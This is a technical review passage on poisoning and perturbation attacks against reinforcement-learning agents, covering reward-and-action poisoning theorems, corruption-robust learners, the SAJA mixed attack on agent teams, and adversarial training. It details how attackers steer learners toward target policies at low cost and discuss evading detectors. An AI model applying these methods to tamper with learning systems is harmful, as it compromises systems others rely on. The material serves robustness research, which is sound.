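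$$\pi_h(s) \neq \pi_h^+(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \tilde V_h^\pi(s) < \tilde V_h^{\pi^+}(s)$$

Departing from the target must therefore look strictly worse everywhere, because a learner may settle on either of two actions that look equally good.

The cost of the attack is the number of replaced actions plus the total size of the false amounts. Rangi and colleagues let the attacker intervene only when the learner's action differs from the target action. They reason that a successful attack makes the learner follow the target most of the time, so tampering with those steps too would add a cost proportional to $T$. In the main setting, all rewards, including falsified ones, lie between 0 and 1.

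### A two-step example

Suppose each episode has two steps and begins in state $S$. The target action in $S$ gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to state $L$, where the target action gives another 0.1. The alternative, action $b$, gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to state $H$, where the target action gives a reward of 1. The target policy earns a total reward of 0.2, while choosing $b$ and then following the target policy earns 1.5. The attacker has to push the value of $b$ below 0.2.

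| Attacker's response to $b$ | Reported reward | Next state | Reward in the next state | Value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | $H$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Report a reward of 0 | 0 | $H$ | 1 | 1.0 |
| Execute the target action | 0.1 | $L$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Do both | 0 | $L$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The reward-only attacker can remove the immediate reward for $b$, but the learner still arrives in $H$ and collects 1 by taking the target action there, which the rule protects. The action-only attacker can send the learner to $L$ instead by replacing $b$, but $b$ then produces the same outcome as the target action, so the two actions tie. Replacing $b$ only some of the time is worse for the attacker, because the value of $b$ becomes an average of 0.2 and 1.5. With a tie, the learner could choose $b$ in every episode without apparent loss, and the attacker would have to replace it every time.

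The combination works because the replaced action removes the future advantage of $b$ and the false reward breaks the tie. A small change to the reward would be enough. If the attacker reported 0.09 instead of 0.1, $b$ would be worth 0.19 and the target would still be worth more, but the difference would be so small that the learner might take much longer to detect it.

### The impossibility result and the attack that gets round it

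Rangi and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a pair of an MDP and a target policy for which no reward-only attack that obeys the rule achieves the goal, and a pair for which no action-only attack does. Both results hold even if the attacker knows the whole MDP. The proof uses the same two-state example for both. The target policy is worth 0.5, and a particular departure from it is worth at least 0.6 under any reward-only attack and at least 0.5 under any action-only attack. Action-only poisoning fails because of a tie, as in the example above.

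The reward-only half depends partly on the rule. In the two-step example, a learner that follows the target never visits $H$. An attacker could break the rule there by reporting 0.05 for the target action in $H$ and 0 for any other action. Choosing $b$ would then be worth only 0.05, and the attacker would falsify rewards only in episodes where the learner chose it. The same attack works in the published counterexample if every episode starts in its first state. If the target policy itself sometimes led to $H$, though, an attacker who always falsified rewards there would have to keep doing so for as long as training lasted. Obeying the rule is therefore one way to limit how much the attacker falsifies, but not always the only way.

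Theorem 2 shows that poisoning rewards and actions together is enough for the attack to succeed if the target actions have positive mean rewards. Whenever the learner chooses a different action, the attacker replaces it with the target action and reports a reward of 0. The attacker doesn't need to know the MDP or the learning algorithm.

The cost follows from a short argument. Because the environment always receives the target action, the learner's choices no longer affect which state comes next. Each departure simply forfeits the reward that the target action would have earned. If $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest mean reward of any target action, then

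$$\mu_{\min} \times (\text{number of departures}) \le \text{regret}$$

Regret is how far the learner's total reward falls short of the best policy's, measured here in reported rewards. Good algorithms for finite MDPs guarantee regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Each departure adds at most 2 to the attack cost, 1 for the replaced action and up to 1 for the false reward. The total attack cost is therefore of order $\sqrt T\, N^{\alpha}/\mu_{\min}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha \ge 1$ describes how the learner's regret grows with the length of an episode.

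If $\mu_{\min} = 0.1$, a learner with a regret of 1,000 after a million two-step episodes departs from the target at most 10,000 times in two million steps, and the attack's total perturbation is at most 20,000. A better learner has lower regret, so attacking it takes less perturbation. The attack takes much more perturbation when some target action has a reward near zero, because the learner can then barely distinguish that reward from the reported zeros.

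### When one channel is enough

The gap between single-channel and mixed attacks disappears if the attacker can report any number as a reward. In the two-step example, a reported reward of −0.9 for $b$ would make it worth 0.1 even though the learner still reaches $H$. Rangi and colleagues give a general version for an attacker who must estimate the mean rewards while training goes on. When the learner departs from the target, the attacker reports a low estimate of the target action's reward, less a small margin $\epsilon$ and less the most that a departure could gain over all the remaining steps. If 0.1 and 1 are the lowest and highest mean rewards in the example, and the attacker already knows them, this formula gives

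$$0.1 - \epsilon + 0.1 - 1 = -0.8 - \epsilon$$

That leaves $b$ worth $0.2 - \epsilon$, just below the target. The total falsification is again of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms.

A learner that knows the legitimate range of rewards can simply clip any reward outside it to the nearest bound, which returns the attacker to the bounded setting. Clipping does nothing against the mixed attack, in which the attacker reports only zeros.

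Action-only attacks also succeed against many target policies. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) assumes that in every state and at every step, some action is worse than the target action when the learner follows the target policy afterwards. Whenever the learner chooses a different action from the target, the attacker replaces it with the worst one. Every other action then looks worse to the learner than the target action, and the number of replaced actions is at most the learner's regret divided by the smallest gap in value between the target action and the worst one. The two-step example violates this assumption in $S$, where the only alternative to the target action is much better.

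The impossibility result for action-only attacks therefore applies only to targets that include the worst available action in some state. This limits its practical importance, because an attacker who only wants the learner to do badly can often pick a slightly less bad target and leave the rewards alone. Liu and Lai prove that their attack, which needs no prior knowledge of the environment, has to replace only a logarithmic number of actions against UCB-H, a standard version of Q-learning for finite MDPs.

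### Several learners at once

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) extends the analysis to multiple agents. In its setting, $m$ agents share an environment, each with its own rewards, and try to learn an equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The attacker wants them to learn a target joint policy instead. An attack counts as efficient and successful if both its cost and the number of times the agents deviate from the target grow more slowly than the number of steps.

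As with a single learner, there are games and targets for which no action-only attack meets this standard, and others for which no reward-only attack does if mean rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Both results cover Markov attacks, which respond to the current situation and not to the history. The 2023 paper also gives conditions under which one channel suffices, and these turn out to be demanding:

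- **Actions only.** In every state and at every step, some joint action must be worse than the target for all agents at once. This can never happen in a two-player game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.
- **Rewards only.** The target action's reward must exceed the largest difference between any two mean rewards in the game, multiplied by the number of steps still to come. In a 100-step game where target actions pay 0.5, all mean rewards would have to lie within about 0.005 of one another.

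The second condition reflects the same obstacle as the two-step example. A reported reward cannot fall below zero, so the attacker can lower the current reward by only a limited amount, while a departure may bring better rewards at every later step.

The mixed attack needs neither condition, as long as the target actions have positive mean rewards. If an agent departs from the target, the attacker replaces its action and reports a reward of 0 to it. The environment then behaves as if every agent had followed the target. Following the target is therefore each agent's best choice whatever the others do, which makes the target the only equilibrium.

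If each agent's regret is at most $\mathcal R$, the attack cost of the mixed attack is at most $2m\mathcal R/R_{\min}$, where $R_{\min}$ is the smallest target reward. The bounds are $m^2\mathcal R/\eta$ for the reward-only attack and $2m^3\mathcal R/\Delta_{\min}$ for the action-only attack, which also requires a condition on the gaps. With ten agents ($m=10$), the factors in front of $\mathcal R$ are 20, 100 and 2,000. We can't rank the attacks by these factors alone, because $R_{\min}$, $\eta$ and $\Delta_{\min}$ measure different gaps and the true attack costs may be well below the bounds.

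Liu and Lai also consider an attacker who has its own reward function but doesn't know which joint policy maximises it. This attacker first explores the environment by taking over every action, while reporting a reward of 1 to every agent. It then applies the mixed attack, using the best policy it found as the target. Against V-learning, a decentralised algorithm for such games, the attack cost and the attacker's loss are both of order $K^{2/3}$ over $K$ episodes, compared with $\sqrt{K}$ for an attacker who starts with a target.

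### Rewards and transitions together

The conference paper *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* treats attacks on rewards and attacks on transitions separately, with a different theorem for each. The longer journal version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), adds a joint attack. Its attacker knows the MDP and looks for the cheapest altered version in which the target policy beats every other policy by a chosen margin. For each state and action, the cost is

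$$C_r\,\big|\Delta R(s,a)\big| + C_p \sum_{s'} \big|\Delta P(s' \mid s,a)\big|$$

The weights $C_r$ and $C_p$ set an explicit exchange rate between the channels, which most studies of mixed attacks lack.

To make an action less attractive, the attacker can lower its reward or make it lead to worse states. Lowering the reward by one unit adds $C_r$ to the attack cost. Shifting probability from a good next state to the worst one adds $2C_p$ per unit of probability and lowers the action's value by $\gamma$ times the difference between the two states' values. With the simulation settings $C_r = 3$, $C_p = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, changing transitions lowers the action's value more per unit of attack cost when that difference exceeds about 0.67. Rakhsha and colleagues construct an attack that shifts probability away from the best states first, then lowers the reward once further shifts are no longer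 worthwhile. Combining the two reduces the attack cost because shifting probability has diminishing returns.

The experiments used a four-state chain and a nine-state navigation task. The joint attack could have a much lower cost than either single-channel attack. On the chain, the transition-only attack became impossible once the required margin exceeded 0.75, but reward-only attacks always worked because rewards in the model are unbounded. In this setting, combining the two channels therefore lowers the attack cost of goals that a reward-only attacker could already reach.

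In the two-step example, rewards do have limits, and the attack succeeds only if it changes both rewards and transitions. Changing transitions alone could make $b$ lead to $L$, but $b$ would still give a reward of 0.5 and be worth 0.6. Also reporting a reward of 0 lowers that value to 0.1.

### What a robust learner can guarantee

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) presents learners that adapt to an unknown amount of corruption in both rewards and transitions, and later work on defence has also considered the two together. These papers measure regret in the true environment. A learner that follows a suboptimal target policy in most episodes has regret proportional to $T$, so any lower bound on the corruption needed to cause that much regret is also a lower bound on the corruption an attacker needs to impose the target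 policy.

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, present two algorithms, BARBAR-RL and BrutePolicyElimination-RL, and measure corruption of rewards, $C^r$, separately from corruption of transitions, $C^p$. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use one total, $C$, for both. Their method runs several learners side by side, each built for a different assumed level of corruption, and uses the results to decide which assumptions to trust.

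| Learner | Regret, omitting logarithms and the size of the MDP | When the attacker must commit | Corruption needed for regret of order $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | $(1+C)\sqrt T + C^2$ | Before the episode | At least order $\sqrt T$ |
| BARBAR-RL | $\sqrt T + (1+C^p)(C^p+C^r)$ | Before seeing the episode's policy | At least order $\sqrt T$, or order $T$ for rewards alone |
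| BrutePolicyElimination-RL | $\sqrt T + (C^p+C^r)^2$ | After seeing each action | At least order $\sqrt T$ |
| Wei and colleagues | $\sqrt T + C$ | Before the episode's actions | At least order $T$ |

The product $C^p C^r$ in the BARBAR-RL bound reflects a weakness of that algorithm and its analysis, not an unavoidable effect of corrupting both channels. Wei and colleagues achieve a bound without any product, against an attacker who also has to commit in advance. Chen and colleagues trace the term to a scenario in which the attacker alters transitions without the learner noticing, so the learner finishes a round with estimates based on bad data. Further corruption then forces the next round to restart repeatedly, and the learner keeps relying on the bad estimates.

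Rangi and colleagues use the defenders' results to argue that no attack can improve on the $\sqrt T$ rate of theirs in general. They cite BARBAR-RL, but they need the bound for BrutePolicyElimination-RL, which covers an attacker who sees each action before attacking. If total corruption stays below order $\sqrt T$, its square stays below order $T$, and this learner cannot follow a suboptimal target most of the time. An attack that must work on every learner with $\sqrt T$ regret therefore needs total corruption of at least order $\sqrt T$. Attacks on particular learners can need much less, as the logarithmic result for UCB-H shows.

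Theorem 2 and the theorem in the last row of the table are both correct, although the last row seems to require corruption of order $T$ where the mixed attack needs only $\sqrt T$. The two papers measure corruption differently. Wei and colleagues define the corruption in an episode as the largest change to any state and action, whether or not the learner tries that action, so a standing rule to replace $b$ and report 0 counts in full in every episode. Rangi and colleagues count corruption only when the learner chooses $b$, which becomes rare. The learner in the last row is still vulnerable to the mixed attack if the attacker can see each action before responding.

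### From finite MDPs to deep networks

Theorem 2 assumes that the attacker sees every state and action, knows the target action for each state, and never misses a departure from it. In the two-step example, if the attacker lets a fraction $q$ of the choices of $b$ through untouched, the average value of $b$ is $0.1(1-q) + 1.5q$. This exceeds 0.2 once $q$ is above roughly 7%, and the learner then prefers $b$. The learner could also discover the replacement if it can check which action the environment executed, for instance by reading a motor's position sensor.

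Continuous actions cause a different problem. In finite MDPs, the learner can match the target action exactly, and the attacker then doesn't have to change anything. A robot policy that samples its motor torques from a normal distribution will almost never produce exactly the target torque. The attacker would have to intervene at nearly every step or accept actions within some tolerance, which the theorems don't define.

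The finite setting also lets a learner estimate each state and action separately. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so a false reward in one state can change behaviour in others, which can help or hinder the attacker. Guarantees for robust learners weaken even with much simpler approximations. In MDPs with a linear structure, the efficient algorithm of Wei and colleagues has regret of order $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$, and their method that reaches $\sqrt T + C$ is too slow to run in practice. More recent poisoning theory makes similar simplifications. For example, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses flipped human-preference labels for log-linear policies, because in richer models the effect of a flip generally depends on the current parameters.

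Finally, the cost bounds rely on the learner's regret growing slowly, which isn't guaranteed for deep algorithms such as PPO in the tasks researchers use them for. Continued exploration alone can raise the attacker's cost. In simulations by Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker's average cost kept falling against a learner with a regret guarantee, but levelled off against Q-learning with a fixed exploration rate of 0.001, because the Q-learner never stopped trying other actions. The lack of a guarantee can also help the attacker. Theorem 1 shows that a reward-only attacker cannot always make the target look best, but a deep agent may settle on a policy that doesn't look best, so a reward-only attack could still succeed.

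## Experiments that attack trained policies through observations and actions

The poisoning theorems concern a learner that is still updating its policy. After training, false rewards usually have no effect, so most mixed attacks at test time perturb observations and actions. The most detailed evidence on this combination comes from SAJA, the attack on teams of agents. SAJA followed an earlier project that tested several channels but never combined them.

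### One channel at a time

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a test suite called MARLSafe. (They are a different group from the one behind SAJA.) They trained teams with two popular algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO, to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II, and attacked them in three ways:

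- The observation test uses FGSM to change each entry of an agent's observation by up to 0.05, so that the agent becomes less likely to choose its best action.
- The reward test flips the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each training episode.
- The action test hands one team member to an adversary, which learns to make the team lose while the other members' policies stay fixed.

The table gives the percentage of 32 games that each team won against the computer. Each side has five units on the map 2s3z and eleven on 11m.

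| Map and algorithm | No attack | Observation | Reward | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, QMIX | 96.88 | 9.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 100 | 65.62 | 0 | 0 |
| 11m, QMIX | 100 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 11m, MAPPO | 100 | 31.25 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text says that the observation test cut win rates to below 15%, but that is true only of QMIX.

The three attacks caused different kinds of failure. Teams with false observations kept fighting but coordinated badly. Teams with poisoned rewards ran away because they had been penalized for hurting the enemy. The traitor in the action test hid behind its teammates and drew them into bad decisions. It did more harm than a missing soldier would have, since ten trained marines can almost always beat eleven computer-controlled ones.

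Guo, Chen and colleagues called for defences that cover all three channels jointly. Running their attacks together would have revealed little about the effect of combining them, however, because the team already won no games in eight of the twelve attacked cases. A second attack could not have lowered the win rate further in those cases. The SAJA experiments use weaker attacks to try to avoid this saturation.

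### How SAJA chooses its perturbations

At each time step, SAJA picks some of the agents at random as victims and runs two gradient searches of 20 steps each. The first search looks for a false state $\hat s$ that maximises

$$L_s = -0.01\,Q\big(\hat s, \mu(\hat s)\big) + 0.99\,\big\|\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big\|_2$$

The second search keeps the chosen false state, $s^*$, and looks for an executed action $\tilde a$ close to $\mu(s^*)$ that maximises

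$$L_a = -0.01\,Q\big(s^*, \tilde a\big) + 0.99\,\big\|\tilde a - \mu(s)\big\|_2$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the clean action, which the team would have taken without an attack. The first term in each formula favours situations that the critic rates as bad, and the second favours any departure from the clean action. The two terms are in different units, so the weights do not mean that distance has 99 times as much influence.

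Guo and colleagues added the distance term because a badly trained critic produces poor attack directions. They compared the combination with each term used almost alone in 15 settings with defended teams, and the combination produced the lowest reward in 12. The distance term did more damage than the critic term in 10 of the 15, even though it does not measure whether a change in behaviour is harmful. This is consistent with the problem of evaluating the critic at the false state.

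Their theoretical argument for the distance term is weaker. They prove that the loss in value is at most a constant times the square root of the change in the team's policies. This upper limit implies that small changes in behaviour do little harm, but it doesn't show that large changes do much harm. For example, a predator that circles its prey clockwise instead of anticlockwise may catch it just as quickly.

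The attacker can do worse by choosing the observation first. Suppose it can show the agent the true state or one of two false ones, A and B, and the critic's values for the results are as follows.

| State shown | Value with the action left alone | Value after the worst permitted change to the action |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 7 | 3 |
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 2 |

The two-step method picks A, because 5 is the lowest value in the middle column, and ends at 4. Joint optimisation picks B and ends at 2. An attacker who changed only the action would have reached 3, so the two-step mixed attack can do less damage than an action-only attack with the same cap. Revising the observation after choosing the action could recover some of the loss, but SAJA makes only one pass.

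The bound that Guo and colleagues prove for single-step attacks does not cover this shortcut, because the proof assumes that the attacker solves the joint problem. The bound is $2\epsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon_Q$ is the critic's largest error. With their discount factor of 0.85, it is about 13 times that error. The proof also leaves out the mismatch between the false state and the true one, and a term proportional to the attack's damage. That damage is the difference between the team's value with and without the attack, and it need not be small.

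### The experiment

Guo and colleagues used a simulated predator-prey task in which either three agents chased one prey or six agents chased two. They trained the teams with two algorithms, MADDPG and FACMAC. MADDPG's critics take the whole team's states and actions as input during training, while FACMAC gives each agent its own critic and combines their estimates with another network. The perturbation was capped at 0.02 for each observation entry and 0.05 for each action entry. Actions run from −1 to 1, so the action cap is 2.5% of the full range.

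The SAJA experiments cover 12 settings, with one, two or three agents attacked in each of the four teams. Each result is an average over five runs of 500 episodes. Both single-channel comparisons use SAJA with one of its two searches switched off.

SAJA produced a lower reward than both single-channel attacks in 10 of the 12 settings. The largest drop was 9.90%, for the three-agent FACMAC team with every agent under attack. We can learn very little from the six-agent MADDPG team, because it scored only 33.67 before any attack, compared with 311.55 for FACMAC on the same task. No attack changed the MADDPG team's average by as much as one point.

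### Which differences exceed the noise

Rewards varied a lot between episodes. For the three-agent FACMAC team under SAJA, the paper reports an average of 175.38 with a spread of 90.22. If the spread is a standard deviation, the standard error of an average over 2,500 episodes is

$$\frac{90.22}{\sqrt{2500}} \approx 1.8$$

The paper describes the spread as a standard deviation in its captions but as a variance in its text. The captions are probably right. If the figures were variances, random noise on the actions of one defended team would have *raised* its reward by more than eleven standard errors, from 316.32 to 319.66. If they are standard deviations, the rise is only about one standard error, which is an ordinary fluctuation.

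The next table shows how far SAJA's average of 175.38 lies below the others for the same team, treating all episodes as independent.

| Compared with SAJA | Average reward | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 194.66 | 19.28 | 2.6 |
| Observation only | 189.20 | 13.82 | 2.6 |
| Action only | 179.34 | 3.96 | 2.6 |
| Random noise on both channels | 177.22 | 1.84 | 2.5 |

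SAJA clearly harmed the team, and clearly did more damage than the observation-only attack. Its damage exceeded that of the action-only attack by only about 1.5 standard errors, and that of random noise by even less.

The full set of results, including those for the defended teams, provides stronger evidence. SAJA had a lower average than both of its parts in 23 of 27 settings. Its lead over the stronger part exceeded two standard errors in only four of those settings, but leading in 23 of 27 would be very unlikely if SAJA were no stronger than that part. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a mixed attack with the full cap on each channel does somewhat more damage than either part.

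These standard errors capture only random variation between evaluation episodes. Each row of the results is for one trained team, and a team from another training run of the same algorithm might react differently.

### Is there synergy?

Guo and colleagues describe the advantage of the mixed attack as synergy. The table gives the reward that each of the four undefended teams lost when three agents were under attack, so readers can check whether the mixed attack did more damage than the separate attacks added together.

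| Team | Observation only | Action only | Sum | SAJA | Random noise on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-agent FACMAC | 5.46 | 15.32 | 20.78 | 19.28 | 17.44 |
| Three-agent MADDPG | 2.81 | 4.85 | 7.66 | 7.33 | 6.51 |
| Six-agent FACMAC | 4.57 | 10.36 | 14.93 | 14.98 | 7.13 |
| Six-agent MADDPG | −0.11 | −0.77 | −0.88 | 0.17 | −0.31 |

In the setting with the largest drop, SAJA did 1.50 less damage than the total from its component attacks used separately. This difference has a standard error of about 3.7 because it combines four noisy averages, so the result is compatible with the joint attack being either slightly more damaging than that total or less damaging.

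Over the 12 undefended settings, SAJA reduced reward by a total of 91.2 points, while the reductions from its component attacks run separately add up to 97.3, a ratio of 0.94. For the 15 defended settings, the totals are 120.0 and 109.3, a ratio of 1.10. Both differences are smaller than their standard errors, roughly 14 and 16 points. One of the largest apparent cases of synergy also depends on a doubtful entry. For the M3DDPG team, the observation-only results for one and two victims have the same average and spread to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

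Adding the damage from the separate attacks is therefore enough to explain the results. The experiment is too noisy to rule out a small interaction between the channels. Detecting one would require many more episodes or identical starting positions for every attack.

### A weak observation attack

Surprisingly, random noise did more damage than the gradient-based observation attack in all 12 undefended settings. The random version of the attack moves every observation entry up or down by the full 0.02, with the signs chosen at random. When every agent in the three-agent FACMAC team was under attack, random noise reduced performance by 14.08 points and the gradient attack by 5.46, a gap of more than three standard errors.

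The starting point of the search may partly explain why the gradient-based attack did worse than random noise. SAJA starts from the true state, where the attacked and clean actions are the same, so the distance term gives no useful direction and the critic alone determines the first step. The search may then settle on a poor perturbation. Measurements of the agents' behaviour are consistent with this explanation, since the gradient-based observation attack typically changed actions less than random observation noise did.

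This also affects the check for synergy. Adding the 14.08 from random observation noise to the 15.32 from the action-only attack gives 29.40, far more than SAJA's 19.28. The comparison shows that an observation-only attack of the same size can be much stronger than the one in the main comparison, but it does not settle whether SAJA is superadditive, because random noise is not one of SAJA's parts.

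The effect of random noise on both channels also roughly matches the prediction from the earlier worked example with random signs. The same team lost 17.44 points with noise on both channels, close to the 17.75-point sum of its losses with noise on observations alone (14.08) and actions alone (3.67).

Coordinated perturbations had a clearer advantage in the six-agent FACMAC team. With three agents under attack, SAJA lowered the team's score by 14.98 points, while random noise on both channels lowered it by 7.13, a difference of nearly three standard errors.

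### Teams with single-channel defences

Guo and colleagues also attacked teams that had trained against an adversary. In two of the defences, PA-AD and ATLA, the adversary supplies false observations. The third, M3DDPG, prepares each agent for harmful actions by its teammates. The table shows the percentage of reward that each team lost to SAJA.

| Team | One victim | Two victims | Three victims |
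|---|---|---|---|
| Three-agent MADDPG, undefended | 2.64 | 4.52 | 5.44 |
| With PA-AD | 4.01 | 6.92 | 6.89 |
| With ATLA | 5.06 | 4.69 | 6.96 |
| With M3DDPG | 3.85 | 6.27 | 6.55 |
| Six-agent FACMAC, undefended | 1.32 | 2.97 | 4.81 |
| With PA-AD | 1.78 | 2.18 | 4.81 |
| With ATLA | 1.77 | 2.70 | 3.19 |

The paper concludes that existing defences cannot stop SAJA and that a well-defended team may be more vulnerable than an undefended one, because better training gives the attacker more accurate gradients. In all the three-agent results, the defended team is more vulnerable, but the largest gap is about 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.1. The nine comparisons also share the same undefended scores, so if chance made the undefended team look slightly too robust, the defended team would look more vulnerable in all nine.

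The defended six-agent teams lost a smaller share of their reward than the undefended one in three cases, an equal share in one and a larger share in two. Guo and colleagues nevertheless say that the defended teams lost a smaller share, and they attribute this to inadequate adversarial training.

A team can lose a larger percentage of its score under attack and still finish with a higher score than another team. With all three agents under attack, the PA-AD team earned 130.69, compared with 127.26 for the undefended team. The M3DDPG team earned 127.37, about the same as the undefended team, and the ATLA team, which had started from a lower score, earned 113.83.

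The comparison also has design problems. The PA-AD and ATLA teams trained for four million steps and the others for two million, so the defence was not the only difference. M3DDPG's training perturbation was the critic's gradient multiplied by 0.001, which may be far smaller than the 0.05 change the attack allows. The gradient explanation needs a separate test, for example with a learned adversary like Zhang and colleagues', which uses no gradients from its victim. If the defended teams were just as vulnerable to such an adversary, better gradients could not explain their vulnerability.

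### Dividing a budget between the channels

In the main experiment, SAJA can use both caps in full. Guo and colleagues tested shared budgets separately on the three-agent FACMAC team. They defined the total budget as the observation cap plus the action cap. They chose five totals from 0.02 to 0.10 and split each in 11 ways, from action only to observation only, for 55 settings in all.

Mixed attacks could match action-only attacks that had larger caps. A mixed attack with caps of 0.03 on observations and 0.03 on actions, a total of 0.06, did about as much damage as an action-only attack with a cap of 0.08. Another with the same total, split into 0.048 on observations and 0.012 on actions, matched an action-only attack with a cap of 0.10.

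No mixed attack did more damage than an observation-only attack with a larger total budget. The attack with caps of 0.03 on both observations and actions did almost as much damage as an observation-only attack capped at 0.04, but its total budget was 50% larger. Guo and colleagues infer that these teams are more sensitive to perturbed observations than to perturbed actions. Mixed attacks may therefore do more damage than action-only attacks because they move budget to the more sensitive channel, even if combining the channels has no benefit of its own.

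The result also depends on adding the two caps together. Measuring the whole perturbation with the Euclidean norm instead reverses both comparisons, because each agent has 16 observation entries and only 2 action entries.

| Attack on each agent | Sum of caps | Largest Euclidean size |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.127 |
| Action only, 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.113 |
| Observation only, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.160 |

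The three attacks did similar damage. The mixed attack is between the other two in size by either measure, but the action-only attack is the largest by the sum of the caps and the observation-only attack is the largest by Euclidean size. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether mixing does more damage in general at an equal budget. Guo and colleagues also compare attacks with different totals, and do not conclude which split does the most damage at a fixed total.

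### Whether a mixed attack is harder to notice

Guo and colleagues conclude from the same experiment that SAJA is stealthier than single-channel attacks, arguing that two small perturbations are harder to perceive than one large one. Even where the mixed attack has a larger total perturbation than the observation-only attack, its largest change to any single entry is smaller, 0.03 compared with 0.04.

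They did not test this with a detector. Their argument would hold for a detector that reacts only when a single entry changes by more than a set threshold, at least if that threshold lay between 0.03 and 0.04. The single-channel attack might evade other detectors better. A mixed attack changes both the sensor readings and the motor commands, so a defender who monitors both has two chances to notice it.

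Detectors can also try to distinguish an agent's sequence of actions from normal behaviour. *CAMA* (Niu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which studies malicious agents that join a team and work together, therefore defines stealth by how closely the sequence resembles normal behaviour. SAJA has a weakness by this standard because its objective pushes actions away from normal. Of the four attacks that altered the FACMAC team's observations, SAJA typically moved actions the furthest.

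Niu and colleagues reduce this kind of exposure by attacking only at the most valuable moments and imitating normal behaviour the rest of the time. SAJA attacks at every time step and, when it doesn't target the whole team, varies only which agents it targets. A mixed attacker could also save its perturbations for critical moments, but it would need to plan over many steps, whereas SAJA optimizes a single-step objective.

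Niu and colleagues also doubt that attacks on both observations and actions are practical, because they typically require the attacker to know the system's state, read each agent's model and control both channels. SAJA, for example, needs the policies, the critic and write access to sensors and commands. A critic is often used only in training, so an attacker who breaks into a deployed robot might not find one. Guo and colleagues leave black-box mixed attacks to future work.

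### Test-time attacks in 2026

Much of the newer work on attacking trained policies still perturbs one channel. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments that perturb only observations, using the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, and leaves attacks on the environment's dynamics to future work. Researchers who mix channels often do so to train agents against the attacks rather than to make the attacks stronger. Erdem and Üre tried mixed attacks on undefended PPO agents mainly as a baseline for their defence, and Lee and colleagues use their pair of attackers to train more robust teams.

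Recent single-channel work also defines damage more broadly than lost reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that must keep a safety cost low while earning reward. One of its baseline attacks searches for false observations that raise the predicted safety cost, and another maximises the change in the agent's action, much like SAJA's distance term. According to the paper, the second kind can strongly disturb a policy without aiming at safety violations. SAJA's results measure only lost reward, so a mixed attack that reduced a team's reward by 5% could have caused many collisions or none.

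## Experiments that train agents against mixed attacks

An agent trained against false observations may still have no defence against altered actions, and vice versa. The defended teams in SAJA's tests all had single-channel defences, so those tests couldn't show whether mixed training closes this gap. For single agents, the main evidence comes from two projects. Erdem and Üre use the ASA-PPO algorithm to train an agent alongside one adversary that perturbs both channels. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the GRAD method to train agents against a growing collection of adversaries.

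### The ASA-PPO training loop

ASA-PPO plays out the ASA-MDP game, and both sides learn with PPO. The adversary is a black-box attacker. It sees the true state and the agent's reward, but not the agent's network or the action the agent has just chosen. Erdem (2025), in *Balancing Mixed Adversarial Perturbations*, the doctoral thesis that followed the article, sets out the loop:

1. Both policies play the game for a fixed number of steps.
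2. The agent's buffer stores the false states and the actions it chose. The adversary's buffer stores the true states and the perturbations.
3. In even-numbered rounds, PPO updates the agent while the adversary stays fixed. In odd-numbered rounds, PPO updates the adversary while the agent stays fixed.
4. The rounds continue until the two sides reach an approximate equilibrium or the step limit runs out.

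Erdem warns that updating the agent and the attacker at the same time can make training unstable. The agent is never shown which action the environment executed, so it treats the altered commands as part of how the environment behaves.

### One output or two heads

The simplest mixed adversary outputs a single vector, with one entry for each number in the observation and one for each motor. Erdem and Üre call this the naive version and report that it mainly attacks observations. They attribute this to the adversary ignoring how a false observation changes the agent's action, and to the fact that nothing stops it from pushing its perturbations to the limit.

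Each channel has its own cap, so perturbing the action never reduces what the adversary can do to the observation. The budget therefore can't explain why the adversary drifts towards observations. An adversary that neglects actions has not learned to use them. Observation attacks may give it a clearer signal early in training, since undefended agents in these experiments coped fairly well with action attacks.

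ASA-PPO gives the adversary's network two output heads on top of shared layers. One head produces the observation perturbation. The action head receives that perturbation as an extra input but must still predict how the agent will respond to it.

PPO also needs the probability of each combined perturbation, and ASA-PPO averages the log-probabilities of the two heads:

$$\log \pi_a(\bar a \mid s) = \tfrac12\big[\log \pi_a(\bar a^s \mid s) + \log \pi_a(\bar a^a \mid s)\big]$$

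This is not the joint log-probability. Because the action head depends on the output of the observation head, the chain rule gives a sum:

$$\log \pi_a(\bar a \mid s) = \log \pi_a(\bar a^s \mid s) + \log \pi_a(\bar a^a \mid s, \bar a^s)$$

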